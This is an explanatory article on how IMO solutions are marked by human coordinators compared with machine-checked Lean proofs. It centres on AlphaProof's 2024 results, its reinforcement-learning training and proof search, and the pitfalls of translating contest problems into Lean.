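# AlphaProof and olympiad proofs checked by machine instead of by graders

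## How are olympiad proofs marked, and what does a proof checker do instead?

AlphaProof is an AI system from Google DeepMind that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Over the next two years, some developers kept to Lean, while other systems wrote olympiad solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, which people or language models then had to grade. Scores from the two kinds of test do not mean quite the same thing, because a prose solution's score depends on a grader's judgment, while a computer checks the steps of a Lean proof.

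### The contest

Each invited country may send up to six contestants to the annual IMO. In 2026 a record 666 contestants from 117 teams met in Shanghai, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours, and may use only writing and drawing instruments. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. The problems call for proofs, and even where a problem asks for a number, the number alone earns little or nothing.

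The Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, chooses the medal boundaries after the marking, so no score guarantees a medal in advance. Under the rules, gold, silver and bronze medals should be in a ratio of about 1:2:3, and no more than half of the contestants should receive one unless two thirds of the Jury agree to go higher. The gold boundary was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), a discussion thread among Lean users. In 2026 the boundaries were 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, counts 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze medals that year, a total of 16 more than half the number of contestants. Since 2015 the Jury has voted on medal counts and bar charts that leave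 out the scores, which makes it harder for leaders to vote in their own students' interest. Whether a score earns gold therefore depends on the year's other contestants as well as on the solutions, and 30 points was enough in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025.

### Coordination

The IMO calls its marking process "coordination". The host country provides a Chief Coordinator and, for each problem, a Problem Captain with a group of coordinators. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, served as a coordinator in 2024 and 2025. His blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes the work from the first briefing to the last meeting.

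Marking starts before the exam with the marking scheme, a confidential document that sets out how many points each kind of progress earns. In Chen's problem in 2024, a snail named Turbo has to cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns with hidden monsters. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. The coordinators first tried the problem themselves, then went through the possible solutions and showed that every optimal strategy fits a narrow pattern. This helped a lot, because coordinators write the scheme before they see any scripts. Even so, the first draft took most of a day. It had items labelled A to K, but only two mattered for almost all scripts. One gave a point for the idea behind the easier case, and the other gave a point for the idea behind the harder case. The team chose long-winded but airtight wording and added an appendix of figures.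 The Jury has to approve each scheme before the contest.

After the exam, two groups read the scripts separately. Each team's leader and deputy leader mark their own students' work using the marking scheme, and the coordinators mark it independently. Markers have little time for a second-day problem; Chen read from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning, with the first meetings the next day. Most of the Turbo scripts earned 0, 1 or 7. Contestants write in their own languages, which mattered less than he had expected for a problem with pictures. It mattered more in 2025, when his problem was about functions on the positive integers and a marker had to notice whether a student had claimed something for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes. Handwriting often gave him more trouble than language did.

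Two coordinators then meet, normally with the leader and the deputy, who make the best honest case for their students. Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* (2024) repeat the joke that leaders are defence attorneys and coordinators are prosecutors, but add that the meetings are much friendlier than that. At the online IMO of 2020, Chen several times offered a higher score than the leader had proposed, because he had deciphered something in the script that matched an item in the marking scheme. Joseph Myers, the analyst of medal boundaries, says in Jiang's thread that leaders are good at finding things in a script that loosely resemble an item in the scheme, and that coordinators are good at refusing points for them.

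If the two sides agree, they sign the score. Otherwise, the case goes to the Problem Captain, then to the Chief Coordinator, and as a last resort to the Jury, which sets the score. Chen reports that in 2024 nobody had to consider taking a case to the Jury.

Much of the effort in marking goes into giving similar scripts the same marks. A leader sees six attempts at a problem, while a coordinator may see a hundred and notice patterns that no single team's work would reveal. The marking scheme helps only to the extent that its writers predicted what students would do. In 2025 Chen's group spent a long time arguing about one deduction that, as far as he remembers, never came up. Students made other mistakes that the scheme didn't cover, such as a construction with a single wrong value, or a final answer that was too low because of a small, fixable calculation error. The scheme was also harsh,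 and several times Chen had to call over the Problem Captain to confirm this to a leader.

### What a marker has to decide

A single score out of seven combines several separate decisions:

- What the script claims. A marker has to work this out from handwriting, diagrams and sometimes a foreign language before anything else can happen.
- Whether each step follows from what came before.
- Whether a gap or an error matters. By the rough scale in the *Contest Rules FAQs*, a tiny slip that the contestant could repair leaves 6 points, and a small mistake away from the centre of the argument leaves 5.
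- How much may go unsaid. When a student writes that something is easy to see, the marker has to ask whether the student knows why it is true or is bluffing. Students may usually cite a well-known theorem without proof, unless it makes the problem trivial.
- What an unfinished attempt is worth. On the same scale, 2 points stand for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for significant progress, and 0 for special cases and busy work.

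The answer to the second of these depends least on the marker. The others depend on conventions, which vary. In *Guidance for problem captains*, advice for an American online contest, Chen (2025) remarks that countries and competitions differ dramatically in how much partial credit they give, and that the IMO is more generous than American contests. One of his sample rubrics, for a problem that asks for all n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors, shows how fine the distinctions get. One solution needs the fact that 2ʳ + 1 is a perfect square only when r = 3. A student who states this fact without proof loses a point, but one who cites the theorem of Catalan and Mihăilescu, from which it follows, loses nothing.

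Points also do not always simply add up. Olympiad markers prefer a wide gap between the scores for solved problems (5 to 7 points) and unsolved ones (0 to 2), so that a total mostly reflects the number of problems solved. In a two-part problem, each half may be worth 2 points and both together 7, which markers write as "2 + 2 = 7". Chen explicitly advises against trying to make a rubric a deterministic algorithm. The rubric covers normal papers, and the Problem Captain decides how to mark unusual ones.

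The British results from 2026 show how this works out. Of the 36 scores that the six team members received, 21 were sevens, seven were ones and six were zeros, which leaves only a 6 and a 3. Partial credit was a small part of the whole, but it could still be decisive. One contestant had four complete solutions and a single point on a fifth problem, for a total of 29, exactly the gold boundary. Without that point the total would have been 28 and the medal silver. (Google DeepMind's entry in 2024, to which AlphaProof contributed, also stood at 28 in a year when gold took 29.)

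### Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a person can write a theorem and its proof as code and have a computer check them. Every expression in Lean has a type, which is the kind of thing it is. For example, the expression 3 can have the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The computer can therefore check a proof mechanically, by checking that the expression has the right type.

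Such expressions, or proof terms, are tedious to write by hand, so most authors use tactics instead. *Tactics*, a chapter of the official textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, compares these to the instructions in an informal proof, such as "unfold the definition, apply the previous lemma". Each tactic works on a goal, a statement that still needs proof, and either closes it or replaces it with new goals. Lean builds the proof term from the whole sequence of tactics. Mathlib, a large shared library, has definitions and proved theorems that authors can use by name, so they rarely start from nothing.

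A small part of Lean, the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted. According to The Lean Language Reference, the kernel only checks proof terms. Tactics can be elaborate and can have bugs, but whatever they produce must still pass the kernel's check, so a bug in a tactic does not make a false theorem acceptable. The check is the same whether a student, a professor or a neural network chose the tactics.

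### A small example

Take the claim that the sum of a natural number with itself is even. In Lean the statement could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The next names the theorem, introduces an arbitrary natural number `n`, and states the claim after the colon. The word `by` begins a proof by tactics, but the only tactic given is `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal, so the theorem is stated but not proved. Lean accepts the file but warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

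To prove it one has to know what `Even` means. Mathlib defines a number `a` as even if there is some `r` with `a = r + r`. The goal is therefore to produce an `r` for which `n + n = r + r`, and the obvious choice is `n` itself:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := by
  exact ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The angle brackets hold a pair, the number `n` and a proof that `n + n = n + n`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves that a thing equals itself. The tactic `exact` offers the pair as a complete answer to the goal. Lean turns it into a proof term, the kernel checks the term, and the warning disappears. Mathlib already contains a more general form of this fact, called `even_add_self`, so `exact even_add_self n` would also work. This is like citing a known theorem, except that Lean also checks that the theorem exists and applies.

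Now suppose the author picks the wrong number and writes `⟨n + 1, rfl⟩`. Then `rfl` would have to prove that `n + n` equals `(n + 1) + (n + 1)`, which is false, so Lean stops with an error. *Notes on Lean* shows the same kind of failure when someone offers reflexivity as a proof that 0 equals 1. The message is "Type mismatch", followed by the type of `rfl` and the type required in its place. In a case like this, the term doesn't reach the kernel, because the part of Lean that translates the author's code rejects it first.

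Lean also rejects unfinished proofs. If an author splits a theorem into two goals and proves only one, the error message lists the remaining goal, which is useful to the author. But Lean gives no partial credit, so a half-solution that might earn 2 or 3 points from a coordinator fails just as an attempt that proves nothing does. An error doesn't usually show that the theorem is false, since a different proof might have worked.

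### What acceptance covers

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. For everyday work, a tick beside the theorem in the editor is enough. But the tick appears even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is a `sorry`, so a more careful reader has Lean list every axiom the result depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but an entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing.

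The strictest check is for proofs that may exploit the system, which according to the manual include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted party writes a challenge file with the statement and a `sorry`, and the other party submits a solution file. A tool called comparator then checks that the two statements match exactly, including the definitions behind them, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. In its most cautious mode, the tool also runs several independently written kernels, because a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that had let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

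The manual separates all of this from what the theorem means. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. If the statement in the example above were `Even (n + n + n + n)`, it would still be true and the kernel would accept a correct proof of it, but it would be a different theorem.

### Evaluation with and without a judge

Judge-free evaluation here means that a fixed program, rather than a person or model, decides whether an argument is correct. Lean does this by applying the same rules to every proof, so elegance does not affect the result. Coordinators do not mark style either, but according to the *Contest Rules FAQs*, graders give no points for what they cannot understand.

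A language model can also grade proofs without a person taking part, but unlike a proof checker, it makes a judgment. It receives a proof in prose, often with a marking scheme, and returns a score. Like a coordinator, it has to decide what the text claims, whether an omitted step matters, and how far a partial attempt got. It may be much cheaper than a panel of mathematicians, but someone still has to find out how often its judgments are right.

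The form of the test determines which of these is possible. In a formal-to-formal test, the system receives the problem stated in Lean and must return a formal proof. Rute (2025) described this arrangement in a discussion of Lean checking tools, where one party writes the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. In a natural-language test, the system receives the problem as worded on the exam paper and returns a proof in prose, as a contestant would, which a coordinator or a model grader has to read. In one mixed form, the system receives the problem in English and answers in Lean. It must first translate the problem, and the kernel checks the proof but not the translation.

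Shortly before the 2025 contest, Myers wrote in Jiang's thread that formal-to-formal attempts are easier to mark, as long as the formal statements are correct and the only possible scores are 0 and 7. He set aside problems that ask the solver to determine something, which raise a separate difficulty. For proofs written in prose, he wanted the coordinators who had marked the students' scripts on the same problem to mark the AI attempts too, since outsiders do not have the marking schemes. He also wanted the system to choose which of its attempts to submit, within a length limit like that of a human script, so that people could not pick the best of a hundred.

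## What did AlphaProof do at IMO 2024, and which of its 28 points did Lean decide?

At the 2024 IMO in Bath, England, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a second Google DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. All four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points, one short of gold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), 58 of the 609 contestants won gold that year. Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs of Problems 1, 2 and 6, which earned 21 of the 28 points. The other seven depended on AlphaGeometry 2's own program for geometric deduction.

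| Problem | Solved? | System | Proof language | What checked the proof | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (algebra) | Yes | AlphaProof | Lean | Lean | Up to three days | 7 |
| 2 (number theory) | Yes | AlphaProof | Lean | Lean | Up to three days | 7 |
| 3 (combinatorics) | No | AlphaProof | Lean | No complete proof | – | 0 |
| 4 (geometry) | Yes | AlphaGeometry 2 | Its own geometry language | Its symbolic engine | 19 seconds | 7 |
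| 5 (combinatorics) | No | AlphaProof | Lean | No complete proof | – | 0 |
| 6 (algebra) | Yes | AlphaProof | Lean | Lean | Up to three days | 7 |

Google DeepMind gave a single figure, "up to three days", for the three Lean problems. The 19 seconds are counted from when AlphaGeometry 2 received Problem 4 in its own language. Problem 6 was the hardest of the six, and only five contestants solved it.

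### Millions of statements to practise on

AlphaProof learned mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. For proofs, Lean can take the place of those rules, because it checks whether an attempt succeeded. But AlphaZero could start every game from the same position, whereas a system that learns to prove theorems needs many different theorems to practice on, and people had written relatively few in Lean.

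The developers therefore fine-tuned Gemini, Google's language model, to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced about 80 million formal statements from about one million problems, according to Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025). Jason Rute explained why it produced so many statements per problem in Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion thread among Lean users started by Eric Wieser, one of the developers. Summarizing a talk by David Silver, a leader of the project, Rute said the team translated each problem in many ways and did not mind if some translations were wrong, because the system could still try to prove or disprove them. For example, if a problem is about positive integers and the translation allows zero, the claim may become false, but finding the counterexample is useful practice too.

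At the contest itself, a wrong translation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the six problems by hand.

### The search for a proof

AlphaProof's developers published their methods in *Nature* in November 2025. Their paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), describes AlphaProof as an agent inspired by AlphaZero. Its core is a neural network that takes a goal in Lean, suggests tactics to try on it, and estimates how promising the goal is. The paper's supplement gives the network's size as 3 billion parameters, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives 30 billion. The developers first trained the network on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic a human author used on it. After this training, the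 network could imitate the next step a Lean author would usually take, but such steps rarely solve an olympiad problem.

A tree search builds on these suggestions. Each node is a state of the proof, meaning the goals that still need proving, and each branch is a tactic. At each step, the network suggests several tactics, six in the published settings, and Lean runs them. The search discards tactics that cause errors and can continue from the new states that the others produce. As results come in, it increasingly favors the branches that look best.

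This differs from chess in one respect. A chess player needs only one good move, but a tactic in Lean can split a goal into several subgoals that must all be proved. For example, a claim of the form "A if and only if B" becomes two claims, one for each direction. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, AlphaProof treats such a point in the tree as an "AND node" and works first on the subgoal that looks hardest, because the slowest subgoal determines when the whole proof is finished. This order also avoids wasting work on an easy subgoal when another turns out to be impossible.

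One of the shorter proofs in the supplement gives an idea of the result. Problem 2 from 2020 concerns four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof first used Mathlib's weighted inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². It then had to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. For this, it called `nlinarith`, a tactic that tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones, and gave it a few algebraic identities as hints. Lean accepts this step only if the tactic finds a derivation, whereas a student might write "the rest follows by multiplying and adding" without having one.

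Wieser told a reader of the thread that AlphaProof searches for proofs in the formal language, rather than finding an argument in ordinary language and then translating it. Graders therefore had no prose proof to read. Lean experts added the explanatory comments in the published files afterwards.

### Lean's verdict as the reward

During the main training, AlphaProof went through its collection of statements repeatedly. A scheduler called the matchmaker chose each statement and set the amount of search for it. Half of the attempts aimed at a disproof, which made sense because many of the statements were false. Each statement started with an allowance of 250 simulations, or passes through the search tree. Each failure raised the allowance by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which a statement would reach after about 27 failures.

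The matchmaker also favoured statements that AlphaProof could still learn from. Statements the developers classed as "interesting" had a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones 0. As the network improved, more of the collection became too easy to be worth another attempt, and the effort shifted to harder statements.

The steps of each successful attempt became training examples for the network. At this stage, about 90% of the training material came from AlphaProof's own attempts, and the rest was the original set of human examples from Mathlib.

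Evaluation without a judge made the most difference in training. No panel of mathematicians could have marked attempts at 80 million statements. A model grader could have, but training would then have rewarded every wrong proof the grader accepted, and the network would have learned to write more proofs like those. Google DeepMind gives a related reason for using Lean, namely that systems working in natural language can produce plausible but wrong steps.

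### Training on the contest problem itself

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also used what its developers call test-time reinforcement learning. It generated up to millions of variants of the contest problem, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, and tried to prove or disprove them in the same way as the statements in its main training. Each success adjusted the network a little, making its suggestions better suited to that problem. According to Google DeepMind, this continued during the contest until AlphaProof found a full solution.

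The search allowance also grew faster in this mode, starting at 125 simulations and doubling after each failure. Nobody had to review the variants, and false or pointless ones did no harm, since only a proof of the contest statement counted.

All three problems that AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof. A Gemini model proposed candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. The developers did not supply the answers.

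### The seven points from geometry

AlphaGeometry 2 did not use Lean. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a small geometry language in which `cong a b c d` means that segments AB and CD have the same length and `cyclic a b c d` means that four points lie on a circle. The first AlphaGeometry had nine such expressions and could not state the 2024 geometry problem, which asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 can state it because its language can express linear equations between angles.

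AlphaGeometry 2 has two main parts, a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine starts from the facts given in the problem and applies a fixed set of rules until it can deduce nothing new. If it still hasn't proved the claim, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again. For Problem 4, the model added a point E on the line BI such that the angle AEB is a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which the engine used to prove the claim.

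Such a search can be quick because the engine is fast. On 25 past problems that it cannot solve without extra points in the diagram, the engine made every deduction it could in 3.4 seconds on average, compared with almost 20 minutes for the old engine.

In one sense, the seven points for Problem 4 also didn't depend on a judge, since a program with fixed rules established each step. But Lean gives a different kind of guarantee, because its kernel rechecks a proof after other software has found it, whereas AlphaGeometry 2 uses the same engine to find and verify deductions. AlphaGeometry 2 also relies on a numerical diagram to check some side conditions, such as whether two points are distinct or two triangles have the same orientation. Its language is much narrower than Lean, covering 88% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and it could not have attempted a problem about a geometric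 inequality.

### The two problems without a proof

Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, which was probably not a coincidence. In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved problems from formal-imo, a set of past IMO problems written in Lean, when given different amounts of time on a TPU, Google's specialized AI chip. The two largest amounts include training on variants, and the smaller ones are for tree search alone.

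| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof solved only about one in five combinatorics problems with 500 TPU-days per problem, a smaller share than it solved in algebra or number theory with two TPU-minutes per problem.

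People also find combinatorics hard to write in Lean. Joseph Myers later wrote Lean solutions to both problems AlphaProof had missed. He reported in Wieser's thread that his solution to Problem 5 was longer than any olympiad solution in the two main public collections, and that the one to Problem 3 was longer still.

### What the scorers still did

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Myers, who had chaired the 2024 problem selection committee, scored the solutions. Both had won IMO gold medals as students. According to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024), they used the same criteria as for human contestants.

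For the three Lean proofs, the graders did not have to check the steps or decide how serious a gap was. But to turn Lean's acceptance into an IMO score, a person has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the problem on the exam paper, then apply the rule that a complete solution earns seven points. Applying the rule is nearly automatic, but comparing the statements requires someone who can read both.

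Google DeepMind did not explain in its announcement how the two scorers did this. Myers, at least, was unusually well prepared. Before the contest, he had written his own Lean versions of all the shortlisted problems outside geometry and full Lean solutions to a few, including Problems 1 and 6. During the contest, he added a solution to Problem 2 based on an argument in the official marking scheme, which an outside marker normally would not know.

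The scoring still differed from ordinary coordination, since Google DeepMind names only Gowers and Myers and mentions no second group of markers. Who the markers were and whether anyone argued the other side would matter a good deal for prose solutions, but it mattered less for the Lean proofs because anyone who runs the same file in the same version of Lean should get the same result.

The version matters when checking these proofs. In Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a reader got an error after copying one of AlphaProof's other proofs into a current copy of Lean, because the developers of Mathlib had since changed a tactic. Wieser told the reader where to find the right version. He also confirmed that the IMO proofs in the *Nature* article are effectively the ones Google DeepMind released in 2024, without the comments, so readers can still check the proofs behind the 21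 points.

Gowers also called one of the program's constructions non-obvious, "very impressive", and beyond what he had thought possible at the time. No proof checker could have given this opinion, and it had no effect on the score.

Google DeepMind also tried a third system on the same six problems. It was based on Gemini and worked in ordinary language, so the problems didn't have to be translated into a formal one. The company reported only that the results "showed great promise" and gave no score. It thanked eleven people, including Evan Chen, for helping to evaluate the system's quality. Outsiders could repeat the check on AlphaProof's proofs, but they had to rely on the company's account of the Gemini system's results.

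### Three days against nine hours

AlphaProof took up to three days, and Scientific American reports that it spent more than 60 hours on some of the problems. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each.

Within minutes of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, asked in Wieser's thread whether one can claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. He added that the students would no doubt have solved far more problems in that time. Wieser joked that a medallist presumably also has to be human and under 20. Buzzard did not dispute the proofs, and in his next message he congratulated the team on going far beyond earlier systems.

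Gowers took much the same view, writing that with so much time per problem the human contestants "would undoubtedly have scored higher". But he thought the result went well beyond what automatic provers had managed before, and that the time needed would probably come down.

Their objection is a strong argument against the medal comparison. The boundary of 29 points came from the scores of students who worked under the time limit. If everyone had had three days, many students would have scored more, the Jury would probably have set the boundary higher, and 28 points might have been worth less than silver. The objection doesn't affect the claim that AlphaProof proved Problem 6, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how long it took to find.

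Hours are also a poor measure of a machine's effort, since its owner can often shorten the wait by adding chips. A budget of 500 TPU-days, the largest in the supplement, would take one chip well over a year, but about 170 chips could finish it in three days. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the time AlphaProof took at the contest but not the number of chips, and the mathematician Floris van Doorn wondered in the thread how much computing had gone into the proofs. In the benchmark results, the computing per problem rises by a factor of 360,000 between the smallest and largest budgets, and the share of number theory problems solved roughly doubles. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the computing budget, even when every proof is correct.

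AlphaProof could also draw on all of Mathlib, while students have to remember the theorems they use. It worked from an expert translation of the problems instead of the Jury's wording that students read.

Lean cannot determine any of this, because its kernel would give the same result whether the proof took a minute or a month, on one chip or thousands, with or without a person's help. Someone has to observe the test or trust the company's account of its conditions. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that in 2025 the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the methods behind AI results, including the computing used and any human involvement.

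Gowers's expectation about speed has held up fairly well. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues used AlphaProof inside a larger system, in which a language model breaks a research problem into smaller goals and passes them to AlphaProof. In one example, AlphaProof worked for ten minutes on a first set of goals and for less than three on a revised set. These times are not directly comparable with those of 2024, because the goals were pieces of a problem rather than whole olympiad problems. The larger system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. A simpler system without AlphaProof, in which a general language model wrote proofs and revised them using Lean's error messages, also solved all nine, but it cost more on the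 harder ones.

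## Who decides that a Lean file proves the problem on the exam paper?

Lean accepted AlphaProof's proofs of three IMO problems, but they were worth 21 points only if each file stated the right theorem and really proved it. Software can now do nearly all of the checking that a file proves a given formal statement, but someone has to read both the statement and the exam paper to see whether they match.

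### A small mistake in Problem 1

Problem 1 in 2024 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets stand for the floor of a number, the greatest integer that is not above it, so the floor of 2.9 is 2. The exam paper also gave a negative example, which Art of Problem Solving's *2024 IMO Problems/Problem 1* reproduces: the floor of −π is −4.

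The answer is the even integers, as Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) confirm. If α = 2m for an integer m, the sum is 2m(1 + 2 + ... + n) = mn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. For any other α, subtracting the nearest even integer changes the sum by a multiple of n, by the same calculation, so only the remainder β matters. If β is between 0 and 1, the floors are all 0 until nβ first reaches 1, when the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of n. If β is between −1 and 0, the floors are all −1 until nβ first drops below −1, when the sum is −(n + 1), which is not a multiple of n either. If α is an odd integer, β can be taken as 1, and the sum for n = 2 is 3.

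In Lean the claim looks like this:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 (α : ℝ) :
    (∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋) ↔
      ∃ k : ℤ, α = 2 * k := by
  sorry
```

The symbols ℝ, ℕ and ℤ stand for the real numbers, the natural numbers (including 0) and the integers. `Finset.Icc 1 n` is the set of numbers from 1 to n, and the vertical bar means "divides". The condition follows Myers's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 1* from Compfiles, a public catalogue of competition problems in Lean. His version leaves the answer blank for the solver to fill in.

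Mathlib also has a floor function whose values are natural numbers, written with a small plus sign after the brackets. No natural number lies below a negative number, so this function returns 0 for all of them. Suppose the translator picks it by mistake:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1_wrong (α : ℝ) :
    (∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → n ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋₊) ↔
      α < 0 ∨ ∃ k : ℕ, α = 2 * k := by
  sorry
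```

When α = −1, the exam paper's sum for n = 2 is −1 − 2 = −3, which is odd, so −1 is not a solution. In the second Lean version every term is 0, so the sum is 0, which every n divides. The same is true for every negative α. For α ≥ 0 the two floors agree, so the answer becomes all negative numbers together with 0, 2, 4 and so on. This theorem is true, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of it. The proof would look like a serious solution, since it would still have to work through all the cases above for positive numbers, with only a line added for negative ones.

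The translator's handling of the answer would affect whether anyone noticed the mistake. If the translator wrote in the even integers, the second version would be false, and a system that also attempts disproofs, as AlphaProof does, could find the counterexample −1. If the translator left the answer blank, the system would return a strange answer, and a marker who knew the official one would see that something was wrong. A problem that only says "prove that" has no answer to check, so a mistake that makes it easier could go unnoticed.

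AlphaProof did not face this trap. In the thread started by Wieser, the mathematician Floris van Doorn asked whether the system had received a faithful statement of this kind, with a blank for the set of solutions. Wieser said it had, with some extra code to protect the blank.

### Junk values

Mistakes like this are easy to make because a Lean function has to return something for every input of the right type. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative number. Among the natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 and 7 / 2 is 3. Lean users call such results junk values when ordinary mathematics leaves the expression undefined or defines it differently.

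Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, which caused a known error in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition problems in formal languages. According to Myers's *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, an AI system attempting Problem 6 from 2001 encountered a statement that wrongly used this subtraction. Such subtraction can give a wrong result even when the correct total is positive. For example, 2 − 3 + 2 is 1 in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean's natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, so the total is 2.

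Myers's rule is that a statement should never require the solver to prove anything about junk values. If a problem assumes something about a fraction, the reader may assume that the denominator isn't zero, so the Lean version must state this as an extra assumption. If the fraction is in the conclusion, the solver has to prove that the denominator isn't zero. The same applies to angles, since the angle XYZ makes sense only if X and Z are both different from Y.

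Some junk values do no harm. The formula n(n − 1)/2 is correct for every natural number, even though Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0, because when n is 0 that result is multiplied by 0. The inequality a < b − c is also safe, because when c is larger than b, it is false whether the right-hand side is negative or 0. A reviewer who finds a minus sign therefore still has to work out whether the junk value can affect the claim.

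### Myers's conventions

Myers keeps IMOLean, a public collection of IMO problems in Lean, and the conventions he follows in writing them. The main principle is that a statement should cover everything a contestant had to determine or prove, without revealing any of the solution. Some benchmark problems have failed to do this because they included only one direction of an "if and only if". In the floor problem, one direction says only that even integers work, which takes a single line of algebra to prove.

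Other conventions settle choices that English leaves open. Mathematicians usually number a sequence from 1, while Lean users number it from 0, so a term such as i times aᵢ becomes (i + 1) times aᵢ. When a problem defines a standard concept for students, as Problem 1 did with the floor, Myers uses Mathlib's definition instead of the paper's. He also removes explanatory comments before giving a statement to an AI system. Contestants may receive the paper in up to three languages, but without notes on how the versions correspond.

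Games need particular care. Myers's conventions require that a strategy depend only on what the player legitimately knows. In the Turbo problem, Problem 5 of 2024, the monsters are hidden and the answer is three attempts. If a translator described the grid, the monsters and the moves correctly but let Turbo's route depend on the whole arrangement of monsters, the answer would drop to one. The grid has 2022 monsters and 2023 columns, so at least one column has no monster, and Turbo could walk straight down it.

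Myers reports in the discussion *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025) that Google DeepMind did not have a formal statement of the Turbo problem ready for AlphaProof on the day it received the exam. He blames the required format, in which everything had to go into a single theorem, with any definitions rewritten as assumptions. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* illustrates the difference with an invented property called "surprising". A Lean author can define the property and then prove that 37 has it, or can write one theorem that begins with an arbitrary property, assumes that it holds under the stated conditions, and concludes that 37 has it. The two forms are equivalent, but a game with boards, moves and strategies is very awkward to state as a single theorem. Myers thinks the Turbo problem is quite straightforward to state with separate definitions.

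### One version for everyone

Myers also argues that all AI systems attempting the same year's problems in Lean should use the same statements, written to conventions known in advance. Contestants who read English all get the same English text. If each developer writes its own Lean version, a difference in scores may come from the translation, and each can choose a form that suits its own system. Published conventions would also let entrants prepare practice problems in the same style.

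Even with a shared text, someone still has to choose the Mathlib version. A system that learned theorem names from an older version may do worse with a new one, but a recent version gives everyone the improvements other entrants have contributed. Myers prefers a recent version, partly because a system that can't keep up with Mathlib would be of little practical use.

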